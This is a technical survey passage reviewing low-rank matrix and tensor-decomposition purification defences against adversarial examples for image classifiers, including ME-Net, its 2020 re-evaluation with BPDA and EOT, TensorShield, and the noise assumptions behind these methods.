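The two best-known accuracy figures for ME-Net without adversarial training, about 91% against transferred attacks and 40.8% against BPDA with 1,000 steps, come from different models. The first model keeps most of the pixels and loses three-quarters of its accuracy when the attacker accounts for the purifier. The second deletes about half the pixels, which lowers standard accuracy by more than five points compared with the first.

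Even so, 40.8% was unusually high for a preprocessing defence. Yang and colleagues used the same training settings for total variation minimization, which smooths an image by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, and BPDA cut its accuracy to 0.4% in 100 steps.

Combining ME-Net with adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 52.8% under 1,000-step BPDA, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone on the same type of network. Standard accuracy was also higher, at 84.0% compared with 79.4%. With a wider network, robust accuracy was 55.1% with ME-Net and 46.8% without it.

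Much of this lead disappeared when the attacker could try more than once. Yang and colleagues ran 100-step attacks from 50 random starting points and counted the defence as successful only if every attempt failed. With the smallest step size, ME-Net scored 44.8% and adversarial training alone 41.7%. Against ME-Net, each restart also brings new random masks, any of which might produce a wrong answer.

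ME-Net's advantage over adversarial training also varied by dataset. Under 1,000-step BPDA, it was 22 points on SVHN's house numbers (69.4% against 47.1%) and about six on Tiny-ImageNet (28.5% against 22.1%), but ME-Net was slightly worse on MNIST's handwritten digits. Yang and colleagues attribute the large gain on SVHN to the especially low rank of its images. However, the best SVHN model also deleted more pixels than the best CIFAR-10 model, keeping only 20–40% in training, so the gain may not be due to rank alone and is weaker evidence for completion.

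### Two attacks designed for ME-Net

Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. In their approximate input attack, the attacker runs the image through the purifier, uses BPDA to find a perturbation for the reconstruction, and adds that perturbation to the original image.

Their projected BPDA attack targets the structure that matrix completion preserves. At each step, it takes the BPDA gradient and keeps only the component in the space spanned by the image's top singular vectors. This is close to the obvious attack on truncated SVD.

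| Attack on CIFAR-10, 1,000 steps | ME-Net, ordinary training | ME-Net, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 40.8% | 52.8% |
| Approximate input | 41.5% | 62.5% |
| Projected BPDA | 64.9% | 74.7% |

Yang and colleagues took these results as evidence that ME-Net resists adaptive attacks, but both attacks were weaker than plain BPDA, so they don't strengthen the evidence for the defence. An attacker who knows more can always use the simpler attack, and a specialised attack that does worse is badly designed. The projected attack does suggest that confining perturbations to the image's strongest patterns is too restrictive on its own. It doesn't show how well such perturbations would do with better gradients, because it had the same weakness as the BPDA attack it was based on.

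### The 2020 re-evaluation

That weakness was the treatment of randomness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the robust accuracy of every one. They chose ME-Net because its evaluation looked thorough even though earlier attacks had broken similar defences.

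Tramèr and colleagues considered BPDA a reasonable choice for ME-Net. However, each step of the original attack used the gradient for a single random mask, and the defence then drew a different mask to classify the result. Restarting the attack does not fix this, because every restart follows equally noisy gradients. Yang and colleagues also reported accuracies of 87.4% and 93.0% against two black-box attacks, one using only predicted labels and the other the classifier's scores, but Tramèr and colleagues note that both attacks generally do poorly against random defences.

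The solution was EOT, which here means averaging the gradient over many masks before each step. Averaging matters a lot for an l∞ attack because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value. Suppose the true average for one pixel is 1 and the mask adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. The gradient from one mask has the right sign about 63% of the time, while the average over 40 masks has the right sign about 98% of the time.

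Tramèr and colleagues obtained two USVT models from the developers of ME-Net, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. They first repeated the original type of attack, using BPDA with 200 steps and an l∞ limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 35% for the ordinary model and 50% for the adversarially trained one, consistent with the published results. Averaging each gradient over 40 masks reduced these accuracies to 15% and 32%.

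The second result is worse than adversarial training without a purifier, which gives the same ResNet-18 design more than 40%. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the cause was the attack used during training, BPDA without averaging. It often failed to find the most damaging perturbations, so the classifier never learned to resist them.

They also trained a model with nuclear-norm minimization, the algorithm behind the headline results, but without adversarial training. The same attack reduced its accuracy to 13%. They did not test the combination of the two, which had scored 52.8%, because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time. No one has directly refuted the 52.8% figure, but it is hard to trust because the closest available model dropped from 50% to 32%.

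The new figures are only upper bounds, because an attack with a more exact gradient than BPDA's can lower a defense's score substantially. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that a purifier based on a different principle, a generative energy-based model, scored 54.90% on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT but 6.08% under an attack using the full gradient.

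### Where the remaining robustness came from

An ordinary classifier scores close to 0% under a strong attack. To find out why the USVT model scored 13–15%, Tramèr and colleagues examined its parts separately.

They found that USVT filled in almost none of the missing pixels on CIFAR-10 images, so its output was nearly identical to the randomly masked image. They then tried using BPDA only for the USVT step, with exact gradients through the mask, but this worked slightly worse than skipping both steps.

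The small size of the images may be part of the reason. In a typical 32-by-96 matrix with half its entries set to zero, the holes act like strong random noise, with singular values of up to about 4.3. Masking also halves the strength of the image's own patterns, so a pattern needs an original singular value of about 8.6 to stand out from the noise. With the pixel statistics used above, at most two patterns besides the average brightness can be that strong. A threshold high enough to remove the holes would therefore blur the image, and a lower one would leave holes in it.

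Tramèr and colleagues next attacked the classifier without the purifier and could not get its accuracy below 10%. Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, but an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image normally pushes accuracy well below that. The classifier's gradients also highlighted features that a person could recognise. Researchers had previously seen this in adversarially trained networks, but this classifier had received only ordinary training on masked and reconstructed images.

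Much of the remaining robustness therefore seems to come from training on ten damaged versions of every image, which teaches the classifier to rely less on any particular set of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a stronger attack could bring the classifier's accuracy below 10%, so the benefit of this training may be smaller than it looks.

Two of the original results fit the same explanation. With adversarial training, the three completion algorithms scored almost the same under 1,000-step BPDA: 51.9% for USVT, 52.3% for Soft-Impute and 52.8% for nuclear-norm minimization. If USVT leaves the holes in place and still comes within a point of the best algorithm, the quality of the completion can't matter much. The number of training masks mattered more. At a p of 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 47.4% with one mask per training image to 52.8% with ten, although both models used the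 same purifier on incoming images. These tests did not average gradients, so they show the relative importance of the defense's parts more reliably than its true level of robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that the randomness could change the model's prediction when they classified the same image repeatedly, because some masks deleted something important. Yang and colleagues had found that a majority vote over ten masks raised robust accuracy from 52.8% to 54.2% under their BPDA attack, which suggests that unlucky masks caused some of the errors.

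This result is discouraging for model-free purification because matrix completion is the only model-free part of ME-Net and has the least evidence supporting it.

### Later completion and robust-PCA defences

Work on matrix completion continued after the re-evaluation, and the original figures stayed in use. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021), for example, compares its own defence with ME-Net's original figure of 55.1% under BPDA.

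*Removing Adversarial Noise via Low-Rank Completion of High-Sensitivity Points* (2021) uses the classifier's gradient to select the pixels that most affect its output (the top 5% on CIFAR-10). It replaces those pixels by low-rank completion and smooths the rest of the image. The method needs no retraining, so it is closer to model-free than ME-Net is.

Its developers reported 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, but the attack used at most ten steps and apparently limited perturbations to 2/255. At the usual limit of 8/255, a ten-step attack that ignored the purifier reduced accuracy to 28.0%. Accuracy was probably higher under BPDA, even though that attack accounts for the purifier, because the perturbation was smaller.

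Pixels that are kept still carry the perturbation, so a follow-up by the same researchers replaces every pixel. It fills in a random half of the image from the other half, then swaps the halves. It also replaces the nuclear norm with a smooth function that approximates the rank more closely. But each half is still estimated from the other, so a perturbation that fits the image's low-rank structure can survive both rounds. Like ME-Net, this defence trains its classifier on processed images.

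Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) takes another approach. Instead of deleting pixels, it splits the attacked image X into a low-rank image L and an error matrix E:

minimize ‖L‖∗ + λ‖E‖₁ subject to X = L + E

The term ‖E‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the errors, which favours a few large errors over many small ones. This suits an image with scattered black and white specks. An l∞ attack usually changes almost every pixel by a small amount, so the term is poorly suited to it.

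Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank matrix recovery with total generalized variation for defending adversarial examples*, combined this kind of splitting with ME-Net's random masks. They added a smoothness penalty that allows gradual changes in brightness, which simpler penalties tend to flatten. On CIFAR-10, under a black-box PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, accuracy was 34.18% with no defence, 53.52% with basic robust PCA, and 71.45% with their full method. Standard accuracy fell from 87.06% to 83.85%.

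The attack in that test was weak, since even the undefended classifier got more than a third of its answers right. The transferred PGD attack used against ME-Net had left an undefended classifier with no correct answers. Li and colleagues tested the defence only against black-box attacks. ME-Net's 91% under such attacks shows that a high black-box score is little evidence of how well a defence will hold up against an attacker who knows the purifier.

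Some defences also use ordinary PCA, but it is usually fitted to a whole dataset, so it doesn't meet the requirement of using no outside data. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes work from 2017 in which dropping the weakest PCA components forced attackers to use larger perturbations. A fixed PCA projection is linear, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly without BPDA or averaging.

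No matrix-completion or robust-PCA purifier is known to have withstood a test like the one that reduced ME-Net to 13–15%. For a purifier with random masks, such a test would average gradients over many masks and allow perturbations up to the full 8/255. Testing a deterministic purifier would not require averaging, but it would still require a well-tuned attack through the whole system, with far more than ten steps.

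## Tensor decompositions of images

A colour image has three channels, each a matrix, so matrix methods need a way to handle all three. Jere and colleagues truncated each channel separately, while Yang and colleagues placed the channels side by side. Tensor decompositions work on all three channels at once. A tensor is an array with any number of indices, called modes. A matrix has two modes, a colour image has three (row, column and colour), and a batch of colour images has four.

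### Four formats

CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition is the most direct extension of matrix rank. It adds up r simple tensors, each made from one list of numbers per mode:

X(i, j, k) ≈ Σ aₗ(i) · bₗ(j) · cₗ(k), summed over l = 1 to r

The rank r is the number of terms. CP is compact but hard to compute. With three or more modes, a best approximation of a given rank may not exist, because the terms can grow without bound while cancelling each other more and more closely.

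Tucker decomposition uses a set of patterns for each mode and a small core tensor G that gives a weight to every combination of them:

X(i, j, k) ≈ Σ G(p, q, s) · A(i, p) · B(j, q) · C(k, s), summed over p, q and s

The ranks are the side lengths of the core, one per mode, so a purifier can compress rows and columns without compressing colour. But the core grows exponentially with the number of modes. With ten modes and sides of 8, it would hold more than a billion numbers.

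A tensor train (TT) has one small matrix for each value of each index, and multiplies them in order:

X(i, j, k) ≈ A[i] · B[j] · C[k]

Here A[i] is a row of r₁ numbers, B[j] is an r₁-by-r₂ matrix and C[k] is a column of r₂ numbers, so the product is a single number. The sizes r₁ and r₂ are called the TT ranks. Splitting the indices between two neighboring factors, with one group for the rows and the other for the columns, turns the tensor into a matrix called an unfolding. *Compressed Sensing with Quantized Tensor Trains (QTTs)* (2026) explains that the ranks of these unfoldings are the smallest TT ranks that reproduce the tensor exactly. The TT-SVD algorithm can therefore build the tensor train from a series of truncated SVDs. For d modes, its error is at most √(d − 1) times the smallest possible error at the same ranks.

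Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Ring Decomposition*, joined the two ends of the chain. The first and last factors become full matrices, and the formula takes the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries:

X(i, j, k) ≈ trace(A[i] · B[j] · C[k])

The tensor ring is meant to avoid two limitations of the tensor train. The train's ranks are small at the ends and large in the middle, and its quality depends on the order of the modes. A ring can start at any mode without changing the result, but the result still depends on which modes are neighbours.

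| Format | What plays the role of rank | Cost for d modes of size n | Numbers for a 32 × 32 × 3 image at rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP | Number of terms | dnr | 536 |
| Tucker | Sides of the core | dnr + rᵈ | 713 |
| Tensor train | Sizes of the links | about dnr² | 704 |
| Tensor ring | Sizes of the links, including the closing one | dnr² | 4,288 |

The Tucker figure leaves colour at its full size of 3, and the tensor-train figure puts colour between rows and columns. The image has only 3,072 numbers, so a tensor ring of rank 8 does not compress it. *Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Trains for Compact Visual Representations* (Loeschcke, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the same rank means different things in different formats.

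### Keeping colour and space apart

One way to flatten a colour image is to give each pixel a row and each colour a column. This turns a 32-by-32 image into a 1,024-by-3 matrix of rank at most 3, and truncating it can only merge colours. Shuffling the pixels would not change the matrix's singular values, so the truncation can't use the similarity between neighbouring pixels. Entezari and Papalexakis rejected this layout for that reason when designing TensorShield.

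The side-by-side layout keeps rows and columns, but treats a pixel's red and blue values as belonging to unrelated columns. A rank-8 copy takes 8 × (32 + 96) = 1,024 numbers. The Tucker version takes 713 because all three channels share eight row patterns and eight column patterns. Sharing loses little of the image if its channels have edges in the same places, as they usually do. It removes more of a perturbation that differs from channel to channel, but an attacker can avoid this by using the same pattern in all three.

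### The quantized tensor train

A tensor train with three modes has only two links to truncate. The quantized tensor train (QTT) creates more links by splitting the image's height and width into factors of two.

In a 256-by-256 image, row and column numbers each have eight binary digits. The two first digits together identify the quadrant that contains the pixel, the two second digits identify the quadrant within that quadrant, and so on down to a single pixel. Using each pair of digits as one index turns a channel into a tensor with 8 modes of size 4, ordered from coarse to fine. *Image compression and entanglement* used this addressing scheme in 2005 to compress images with methods from quantum physics. Loeschcke and colleagues explain that the digits should be paired because putting all the row digits before all the column digits would create a bottleneck between coarse structure in one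 direction and fine structure in the other.

With a maximum rank of 16, the link sizes, including the two ends, are 1, 4, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16, 4 and 1. Each core holds 4 times the product of the link sizes on either side of it:

16 + 256 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 256 + 16 = 4,640

The decomposition stores 7% as many numbers as the original 65,536. A truncated SVD with the same storage could keep only nine patterns. Doubling the side of the image would quadruple the number of pixels but add just one more core of 1,024 numbers.

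The rank at a link limits how varied the blocks of the image can be. After four levels, the image is divided into 256 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and a rank of 16 means that every block is a mixture of the same 16 patterns. A maximum rank of 16 also limits the 64 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and the 1,024 blocks of 8 by 8. It has no effect at the other links, where the rank can't exceed 16 anyway.

An image therefore takes little storage if its blocks resemble one another at several scales. *trainsum* (2026) derives exact ranks for some one-dimensional functions: 1 for an exponential, 2 for a cosine and p + 1 for a polynomial of degree p. Smooth shading, straight vertical and horizontal edges, and textures that repeat every 2, 4 or 8 pixels all take little storage. The diagonal line that needed the full matrix rank of 32 has a QTT rank of 1, because a pixel is on the line exactly when each digit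 of its row number equals the corresponding digit of its column number, and each core handles one pair of digits. Irregular detail, such as foliage, lettering or facial features, takes more storage because its blocks have little in common.

Random static takes the most storage of all, which makes the format attractive for removing noise. Of the 4,640 numbers, 1,312 are redundant because different cores can produce the same image, leaving 3,328 free numbers for 65,536 pixels. If an image has exactly rank 16 and the noise is weak, truncation keeps about 5% of the energy of random noise, by the same reasoning as for truncated SVD.

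Some patterns that an attacker could use also have low QTT rank. Low rank doesn't require smoothness, as *Who can compete with quantum computers?* (2026) notes, and any 8-by-8 tile repeated across the image uses only one of the 16 patterns at each restricted link. If the tile raises or lowers every pixel value by 8/255, its single nonzero singular value at those links is about 8.0. The largest singular value of a random perturbation of the same size is about 1.3, so truncation is much more likely to keep the tile.

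The savings also depend on image size. A 32-by-32 channel has five cores, and no link between them needs a rank above 16. A cap of 16 therefore removes nothing, and the cores use 1,568 numbers to store 1,024 pixels. Based on experiments with three-dimensional data, Loeschcke and colleagues suggested that QTT becomes useful at a side length of about 512. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, so a QTT purifier for them needs a much lower rank or another way to remove the perturbation.

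### What compression costs the classifier

In *Convolutional Neural Networks with Transformed Input based on Robust Tensor Network Decomposition* (2018), Ong, Ng and Kuo gave reconstructed images to classifiers, without retraining them, to measure how much each format reduces accuracy. On unattacked ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 74.8% for the originals to 69.3% with Tucker at 34% of the original storage, 65.5% with a tensor train at 50%, and 53.5% with CP at 46%. On CIFAR-10, the tensor train reduced accuracy least, from 85.8% to 83.3%, but used the most storage. The CP algorithm was too unstable to give any result for MNIST.

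Ong and colleagues proposed that classifiers are vulnerable because the singular values of real images are close together. They measured how steeply the singular values fall across the unfoldings. The slope was −0.40 for MNIST, −0.38 for SVHN, −0.17 for CIFAR-10 and −0.072 for ImageNet, which roughly matches the order of the datasets' robustness to attacks. This is weak evidence that close singular values cause the vulnerability, because there are only four datasets and they also differ in size, colour and number of classes. Most attacks on ImageNet flattened the slope only slightly, to between −0.066 and −0.069, while the standard deviation between images was 0.019. Random noise flattened it more, to −0.061, so the slope does not distinguish an attack from noise.

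Their "robust" version of TT-SVD merges patterns whose singular values are close together. They used it to detect attacks, flagging an image if it differed from its reconstruction by more than a fixed threshold. The detector caught 93.2% to 99.7% of attacks when the attacker knew only the classifier. However, the test used 337 of 1,000 images, chosen because their clean versions fell below the threshold. On the full set, the detector would have flagged about two-thirds of the unattacked images.

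### Truncation under attack

Early results for tensor purifiers looked excellent. Cho, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *Applying Tensor Decomposition for the Robustness against Adversarial Attack*, reconstructed each image with CP or Tucker before classifying it. With Tucker, they left the colour mode uncompressed to preserve colour information. Four attacks had reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0%, and CP restored it to 92.5–94.7%. On ImageNet, Tucker restored accuracy to 65.0–73.8%, compared with 77.6% on the original clean images.

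The attacks made these figures easier to reach. Cho and colleagues looked for small perturbations, trying 100 sizes for FGSM. A perturbation just large enough to change the classifier's answer leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes, where almost any further change may restore the right answer. They also tested on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the size of the training set, so the classifier may have seen them before.

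All four attacks were oblivious. Cho and colleagues argued that the method would also resist an attacker who knew about it, because each decomposition starts from random numbers and has no fixed weights to attack. They did not test this, and their argument does not account for BPDA with EOT, which greatly reduced ME-Net's accuracy even though ME-Net's completion step also had no fixed weights.

TensorShield faced perturbations of a fixed size. Entezari and Papalexakis first published its main results in February 2020, and the final paper followed in 2022. They attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet with an l∞ limit of 4 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and then purified the images:

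| Purifier | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under FGSM | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.10% | 18.40% | Not given |
| Randomized JPEG | 44.60% | 29.40% | 410 s |
| CP, single images | 48.11% | 41.38% | 5,500 s |
| Tucker, batches of 30 | 49.37% | 40.07% | 1,050 s |
| Tensor train, single images | 49.75% | 42.32% | 530 s |
| Tensor train, batches of five | 51.53% | 43.59% | 675 s |

The attacks were standard ones from a software library, and the paper describes no adaptive attack. PGD may also have been poorly tuned, since it left the classifier with 11% accuracy, while a strong version usually reduces an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy to almost zero. Entezari and Papalexakis chose the ranks and batch sizes using images attacked with FGSM. They did not report accuracy on purified ImageNet images without an attack, so it is unknown how much the defence reduces accuracy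 on clean images.

All the tensor formats scored within four points of each other under PGD, which suggests that truncation matters more than the choice of format. The single-image tensor train is ordinary matrix truncation. It has one link between rows and columns and another between columns and colours. The second link's rank can't exceed 3, so the rank cap of 40 limits only the first. The result is the truncated SVD of the image with its channels side by side, the layout ME-Net also uses.

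Entezari and Papalexakis also tried choosing the middle rank at random from 70, 90 and 110, to make the defence harder to anticipate. Accuracy under PGD was 50.48%. This attack did not account for the purifier, so the test does not show whether randomness would hinder one that did.

### When images share a batch

The version with batches of five has ranks of 5, 90 and 3. The first and last are already as large as they can be, so again only the middle rank limits the approximation. This amounts to stacking the five images on top of one another and truncating the resulting matrix to rank 90, so all five images have to be built from the same 90 row patterns.

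In the batch version, each image's reconstruction depends on the other images in the batch. The same photograph could therefore be labelled correctly in one batch and incorrectly in another. Robust accuracy then depends on how the tester groups the images as well as on the defence. Because the batch version uses images other than the one it is processing, it also fails the "no outside data" test for a model-free purifier, unlike the single-image version.

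When images share a batch, an attacker could also influence the result for one image without altering it, by submitting others to the same batch. High-contrast images would take up many of the 90 patterns and leave fewer for the target. An image that strongly displays the perturbation's pattern could help the perturbation survive in the rest of the batch. The threat model would have to specify whether the attacker controls the other images. The TensorShield experiments did not cover this case.

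Entezari and Papalexakis thought batches worked better because they reveal structure shared by the perturbations. The gain under PGD was only 1.8 points, and the rank rose from 40 to 90 with the batch size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shared structure. Larger batches did not help further, and accuracy under PGD was 51.01% with ten images.

### Truncating a network's internal features

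A defence can also apply a truncated decomposition to the numbers inside the network. In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition*, Patel, Allie and colleagues (2025) did this with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space so that matching pairs lie close together. Without retraining CLIP, they decomposed the features that a layer produces, rebuilt them at low rank, and passed on a mixture of about 80–90% rebuilt and 10–20% original features.

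Patel and colleagues used ten-step PGD with an l∞ limit of 8/255 to push each image away from its caption. They then measured Recall@1, the share of searches whose top result is the correct match, on two sets of captioned photographs, Flickr30K and COCO. A tensor train decomposition on the last five blocks of the network raised Recall@1 from 7.5% to 19.8% on Flickr30K and from 3.8% to 11.9% on COCO. Tucker decomposition reached 15.4% on Flickr30K and 11.2% on COCO, and CP decomposition reached 10.0% and 7.3%.

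Low ranks worked best. With a tensor train on the final layer only, Recall@1 on Flickr30K peaked at 10.7% at ranks of 8 to 32. It dropped to 7.6%, almost the same as with no defence, at the highest ranks tested, up to 512. This is consistent with the perturbation mainly affecting the weaker patterns in the features.

The improvement is real, but even the best version returned the wrong top result for four out of five searches on Flickr30K. The attack used CLIP's gradients and apparently didn't account for the decomposition, so it was probably oblivious too. Patel and colleagues describe decomposing three-mode tensors, but CLIP's features for a single image form a matrix, so the third mode is probably the batch. The results may therefore also depend on which other images are in the batch. Processing took 1.22 times as long with one layer truncated and 3.93 times as long with five.

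### Patches and factorized weights

In *Robust Adversarial Defense by Tensor Factorization*, Bhattarai, Kaymak and colleagues (2023) truncated both the image and the classifier. Their purifier cuts an image into overlapping square patches, stacks them into a tensor, and truncates it with a Tucker or tensor-train decomposition. It then puts the patches back and averages them where they overlap. With 8-by-8 patches taken at every position, most output pixels are averages of 64 estimates, so some of the benefit may come from plain smoothing.

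They also factorized the network's weights to speed it up and discard minor features that a perturbation might exploit. A convolutional layer's weights form a four-mode tensor, and Tucker decomposition replaces the layer with three smaller ones. They published no comparison of the defence with and without this step, so its contribution is unclear.

| Dataset and limit | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best model on the leaderboard |
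|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 85.59% | 70.24% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 128/255 | 86.61% | 77.73% | 84.86% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 60.12% | 42.68% | 42.67% |

Bhattarai and colleagues presented these figures as competitive with the best models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, but the two columns of attacked accuracy measure different things. RobustBench runs AutoAttack against the complete defence. They ran it on the classifier alone and then purified the attacked images, so their figures describe an oblivious attack.

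They also tuned the patch size, overlap and ranks on attacked validation images, separately for each classifier, dataset and norm. On CIFAR-10, under the l∞ attack with a wide classifier and Tucker decomposition, the five best settings gave robust accuracies from 61.48% to 71.60% and standard accuracies from 71.59% to 90.75%. A defender who doesn't know which norm the attacker will use could not tune the purifier this way. The tuning also uses outside data, and factorizing the weights changes the classifier, so the complete defence is not model-free.

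The largest gap to the leaderboard was about seven points, under the l2 attack. Bhattarai and colleagues suspected this was because the Tucker and tensor-train decompositions minimise squared error when fitting an image, which may leave part of the perturbation in the reconstruction. They suggested minimising absolute error instead.

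## What these methods assume about noise

Most of the decompositions described so far fit a low-rank image to the input by minimising squared error, the sum of the squared pixel differences between the two. *Generalized Canonical Polyadic Tensor Decompositions with General Symmetry* (2026) still calls this the conventional choice for CP. The statistical justification for squared error depends on a model of the noise, and adversarial perturbations depart from that model in several ways, some more damaging than others.

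### Squared error and Gaussian noise

The derivation is short, and Hong, Kolda and Duersch (2018), in *Generalized Canonical Polyadic Tensor Decomposition*, set it out step by step. Suppose each observed pixel xᵢ is a true value mᵢ from a low-rank image plus some noise. The noise values are independent of one another and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability density of one pixel is then

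p(xᵢ | mᵢ) = exp(−(xᵢ − mᵢ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

Because the pixels are independent, the density of the whole image is the product of these terms. Maximum likelihood selects the low-rank image that makes this product as large as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum to minimise:

Σ (xᵢ − mᵢ)² / 2σ² + a constant

Since σ is the same for every pixel, the image with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest squared error, whatever the value of σ. For a matrix of known rank, truncated SVD finds that image. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, therefore describe truncated SVD as the maximum likelihood estimator under Gaussian noise.

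The errors are squared because the noise is assumed to be Gaussian, and all pixels have equal weight because they share the same σ. The sum has no terms linking one pixel to another because the noise is assumed to be independent across pixels. As a result, squared error doesn't depend on how the errors are arranged. Regular stripes of ±8/255 and random static of ±8/255 have the same squared error, so they are equally probable as noise under this model.

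A least-squares fit can still be useful when the noise is not Gaussian. The Eckart–Young theorem holds for any matrix. But without assuming Gaussian noise, there is no reason to think the fit is the most probable clean image, and only experiments can show how well it works.

### Other losses for other kinds of noise

The appropriate loss depends on the noise. *Low-rank Matrix Factorization under General Mixture Noise Distributions* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) uses a family of distributions whose density is proportional to exp(−η|e|ᵖ), where e is the error and η sets the scale. The distribution is Laplace when p is 1, with a sharp peak and long tails, and Gaussian when p is 2. It approaches the uniform distribution as p grows without limit. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) lists the loss for each distribution.

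Suppose five pixels come from a flat patch whose true value is 0.5, and a fault has changed one of them to 1.0. Fitting a single value to all five gives:

| Noise model | Quantity to minimise | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Sum of absolute errors | 0.50 |
| Gaussian | Sum of squared errors | 0.60 |
| Uniform | Largest error | 0.75 |

The absolute-value loss recovers the true value because it gives the median, which one extreme pixel can't change, so it suits errors that are large but rare. If an attacker instead raises all five pixels by 8/255, all three fitted values rise by 8/255. Changing the loss does not help when the model can fit the perturbation exactly.

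An l∞ attack is also the opposite of sparse. Kurtosis measures how much rare large values dominate a distribution. It is 6 for Laplace noise, 3 for Gaussian noise, 1.8 for uniform noise, and 1, the lowest possible value, for an even mix of +ε and −ε. Switching to absolute error, as Bhattarai and colleagues suggested, would therefore move the noise model further from an l∞ perturbation.

Uniform noise is the closest match of the three, but assuming it does little to help a purifier identify the clean image. If the noise is uniform between −ε and ε, every low-rank image within ε of the attacked one has the same likelihood.

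Cao and colleagues fitted a mixture of several such distributions, so that the algorithm could learn the shape of the noise from the data. They also added a term for noise that clusters in neighbouring pixels. This term suits the scientific images they worked on, where damaged sensors leave stripes on top of random noise. Even this model assumes that the errors are independent of the image.

### When robust PCA can separate errors from an image

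Robust PCA, which splits an image into a low-rank part L and an error part E, is the best-known use of the absolute-value loss. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) developed it in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* because one badly corrupted entry can push the result of ordinary PCA arbitrarily far from the truth. They proved that minimising ‖L‖∗ + λ‖E‖₁, with λ = 1/√n for an n-by-n matrix, recovers both parts exactly with probability close to 1. The errors can have any size and sign, and they can affect a fixed fraction of all entries.

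The theorem has three main conditions:

- The rank must be at most about n/(log n)², up to a constant.
- The image's patterns must be spread out over many pixels. A single bright pixel on a black background is both sparse and rank 1, so nothing determines which part it belongs to.
- The positions of the errors must be random. If all the errors fall in one column, they can cancel that column, and no method could restore it.

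An attacker who changes only a few pixels chooses which ones, so the third condition fails.

The errors from an l∞ attack are not sparse. Suppose a perturbation moves every pixel of an n-by-n channel by exactly ε. Putting it in the error part, where it belongs, adds λ · n² · ε = n^1.5 · ε to the objective. Leaving it in the image adds at most its nuclear norm, which is no more than √n times its l2 norm of n · ε, or n^1.5 · ε. Leaving the perturbation in the image therefore never adds more to the objective than removing it, however the attacker arranges the signs. For a 32-by-32 channel and an ε of 8/255, removing it adds 5.7, while leaving it in adds at most 1.0 for stripes and about 4.8 for random static. In both cases the correct split is not the minimum, so minimizing the objective does not lead to it.

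### What matrix-completion theory requires

The theory behind ME-Net's completion step makes different assumptions. Chatterjee (2012), in *Matrix estimation by Universal Singular Value Thresholding*, starts with an unknown matrix M and a noisy matrix X. The noise does not have to be Gaussian, but the entries of X must be independent, and the expected value of each must equal the corresponding entry of M. A random mask hides some entries of X, each independently of the rest. The method's mean squared error then has an upper bound that depends on the nuclear norm of M.

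Yang and colleagues adopt both conditions for ME-Net, with M as the clean image and X as the attacked image. But they also describe adversarial perturbations as "carefully generated structured noise", which is hard to reconcile with the assumption of independent entries.

Adversarial perturbations also violate the zero-mean condition. For a linear classifier, the most damaging l∞ perturbation is always ε times the sign of each weight, so repeating the attack and averaging the results would give the same attacked image. PGD with random starting points varies more, but every run still pushes the loss upwards, so there is no reason to expect the perturbations to average to zero.

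The theorem applies if M is the attacked image, because Chatterjee explicitly allows X to equal M with no noise. But it then guarantees only that the completed matrix will be close to the attacked image.

In practice the limit is too loose to show whether a perturbation survives. For a 32-by-96 matrix with half its entries hidden and pixel values that average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the main term of the limit is at least 0.125 after rescaling to the theorem's range of −1 to 1. That figure leaves out a constant that the theorem does not specify. On the same scale, an 8/255 perturbation has a mean squared size of 0.004.

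Chatterjee also proved that, without assumptions about the true matrix, no procedure can reliably determine from the data alone whether a non-trivial estimator's error is small. The received image alone is therefore not enough to reliably confirm that a purifier has recovered the clean image accurately.

### A threshold for random noise

Truncated SVD needs someone to choose the rank. Gavish and Donoho replaced this choice with a formula. For a large n-by-n matrix with independent, zero-mean noise of standard deviation σ, the best rule of the form "discard every singular value below a cutoff" uses the cutoff

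(4/√3) · √n · σ ≈ 2.309 · √n · σ

Noise alone produces singular values up to about 2 · √n · σ. A pattern only slightly stronger than this is visible in the data, but noise distorts it so much that keeping it adds more error than removing it. For a true rank of r, the formula guarantees a squared error of at most 3nrσ² in large matrices, compared with 5nrσ² for truncation at the true rank.

For a 32-by-32 channel and a σ of 8/255, the cutoff is 0.41. At that strength, the largest singular value is 0.35 for random static and 1.0 for stripes. Applied to each pattern alone, the rule would therefore discard the static and keep the stripes, even though both have the same histogram, with half the pixels raised and half lowered.

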